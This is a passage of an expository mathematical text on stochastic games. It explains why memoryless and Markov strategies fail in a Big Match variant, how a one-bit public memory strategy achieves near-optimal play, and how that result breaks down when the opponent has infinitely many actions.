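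Nowak and Raghavan (1991), in *Positive Stochastic Games and a Theorem of Ornstein*, used this game to show that no memoryless strategy works from all positions at once. The same argument defeats Markov strategies in the original game, with the stage number in place of the position. Let f(k) be the probability that he plays A at position k. She can beat him from a high enough starting position. If the f(k) have a finite sum, she always chooses 1. If the sum is infinite, she always chooses 0, and he almost certainly plays A before the position falls to 0.

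For example, f(k) = 1/(k + 1)² has a finite sum, and he wins from position 99 with probability 0.01 if she always chooses 1. With f(k) = 1/(k + 1), the sum is infinite, and he wins from position 99 with probability 0.01 if she always chooses 0.

The first of these rules looks best stage by stage. At every position, 1/(k + 1)² is his optimal probability in a one-stage game whose payoffs are the values of the next positions. The rule keeps the expected value of his position from falling, but it lets her move him up forever through positions that are each worth more than 1/2 without ever giving him a payoff.

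### One visible bit is enough

Kiefer and colleagues proved that if Player 1's goal is to reach a target state, he needs only one public bit of memory to be within ε of the value from every starting position at once. Their theorem covers all such games with countably many states and finitely many actions in each.

In the Big Match on the natural numbers, the player can use the bit to choose between two ceilings. He divides the positions into blocks that end at 50, 150, 350, 750 and so on, each twice as long as the one before. His ceiling is the top of the next block when the bit is off and the top of the current block when it is on. He starts with the bit off, turns it on when the position climbs into a higher block, and turns it off when the position drops into a lower one. At a distance d below his ceiling, he plays A with probability 1/(d + 1)².

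Suppose the game starts at 99 in the second block, so his ceiling is 350. If the position climbs past 150, the bit turns on, and if it then drops back to 150, the bit turns off. The ceiling stays at 350 in both cases. It never goes up, and it comes down to 150 only when the position falls to 50, in the first block.

With a fixed ceiling, his prospect is 1/2 − 1/(2(d + 1)), and by the 1968 calculation its expected value never falls, whatever she chooses. Changing the ceiling lowers his prospect, but he is then at least a whole block below the new ceiling. Because the blocks double in length, the initial shortfall and the losses from all possible changes total less than 1/200 + 1/400 + 1/800 + … = 0.01. The game is also certain to end, because there are only finitely many positions up to his ceiling and he plays A with positive probability at each. He therefore wins with probability at least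 0.49 from every start.

Both replies that beat the memoryless rules now fail. From position 99, he is certain to win if she always chooses 1, because he plays A by position 350. If she always chooses 0, he reaches position 0 with probability 0.996.

For starting positions near 0, where the value is well above 1/2, he has to adjust the probabilities to get close to the value. The general proof does this with two copies of the state space, one for bit 0 and one for bit 1. It fixes his actions on one finite set of states after another, and the i-th step reduces what he can guarantee by at most ε/2ⁱ.

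The bit is public, since she can work it out from the positions she has seen. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Hansen and colleagues that a fixed number of public memory states guarantees him nothing in the original Big Match, because here the state of the game stores the count. The position can take infinitely many values, and he sees it at every stage without using any memory, whereas in the original game he would have to store it himself. A clock could not replace the position, which depends on her choices as well as on how long they have played.

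### When she has infinitely many actions

The one-bit theorem fails if Player 2 can choose among infinitely many actions. Kiefer and colleagues add a state where she picks the starting position, and play returns to it whenever Player 1 loses. They also make him announce his probability of playing A before she chooses her action. This doesn't affect what a memoryless strategy guarantees, because she knows the strategy anyway.

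He now has as many attempts as he needs, and with enough memory he can win each with probability at least 1/4, so he is certain to win eventually. A memoryless strategy still guarantees nothing. She can start the first attempt so high that he wins it with probability at most ε/2, the second so high that this probability is at most ε/4, and so on. His chance of ever winning is therefore at most ε.

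If she can also delay the start of each attempt for as long as she likes, Markov strategies are also useless, because she can wait for stages at which his probabilities suit her. Kiefer and colleagues then proved that in one game of this type, even a clock and any fixed number of private memory states guarantee him nothing, although with unlimited memory he could win with probability 1 from every state.
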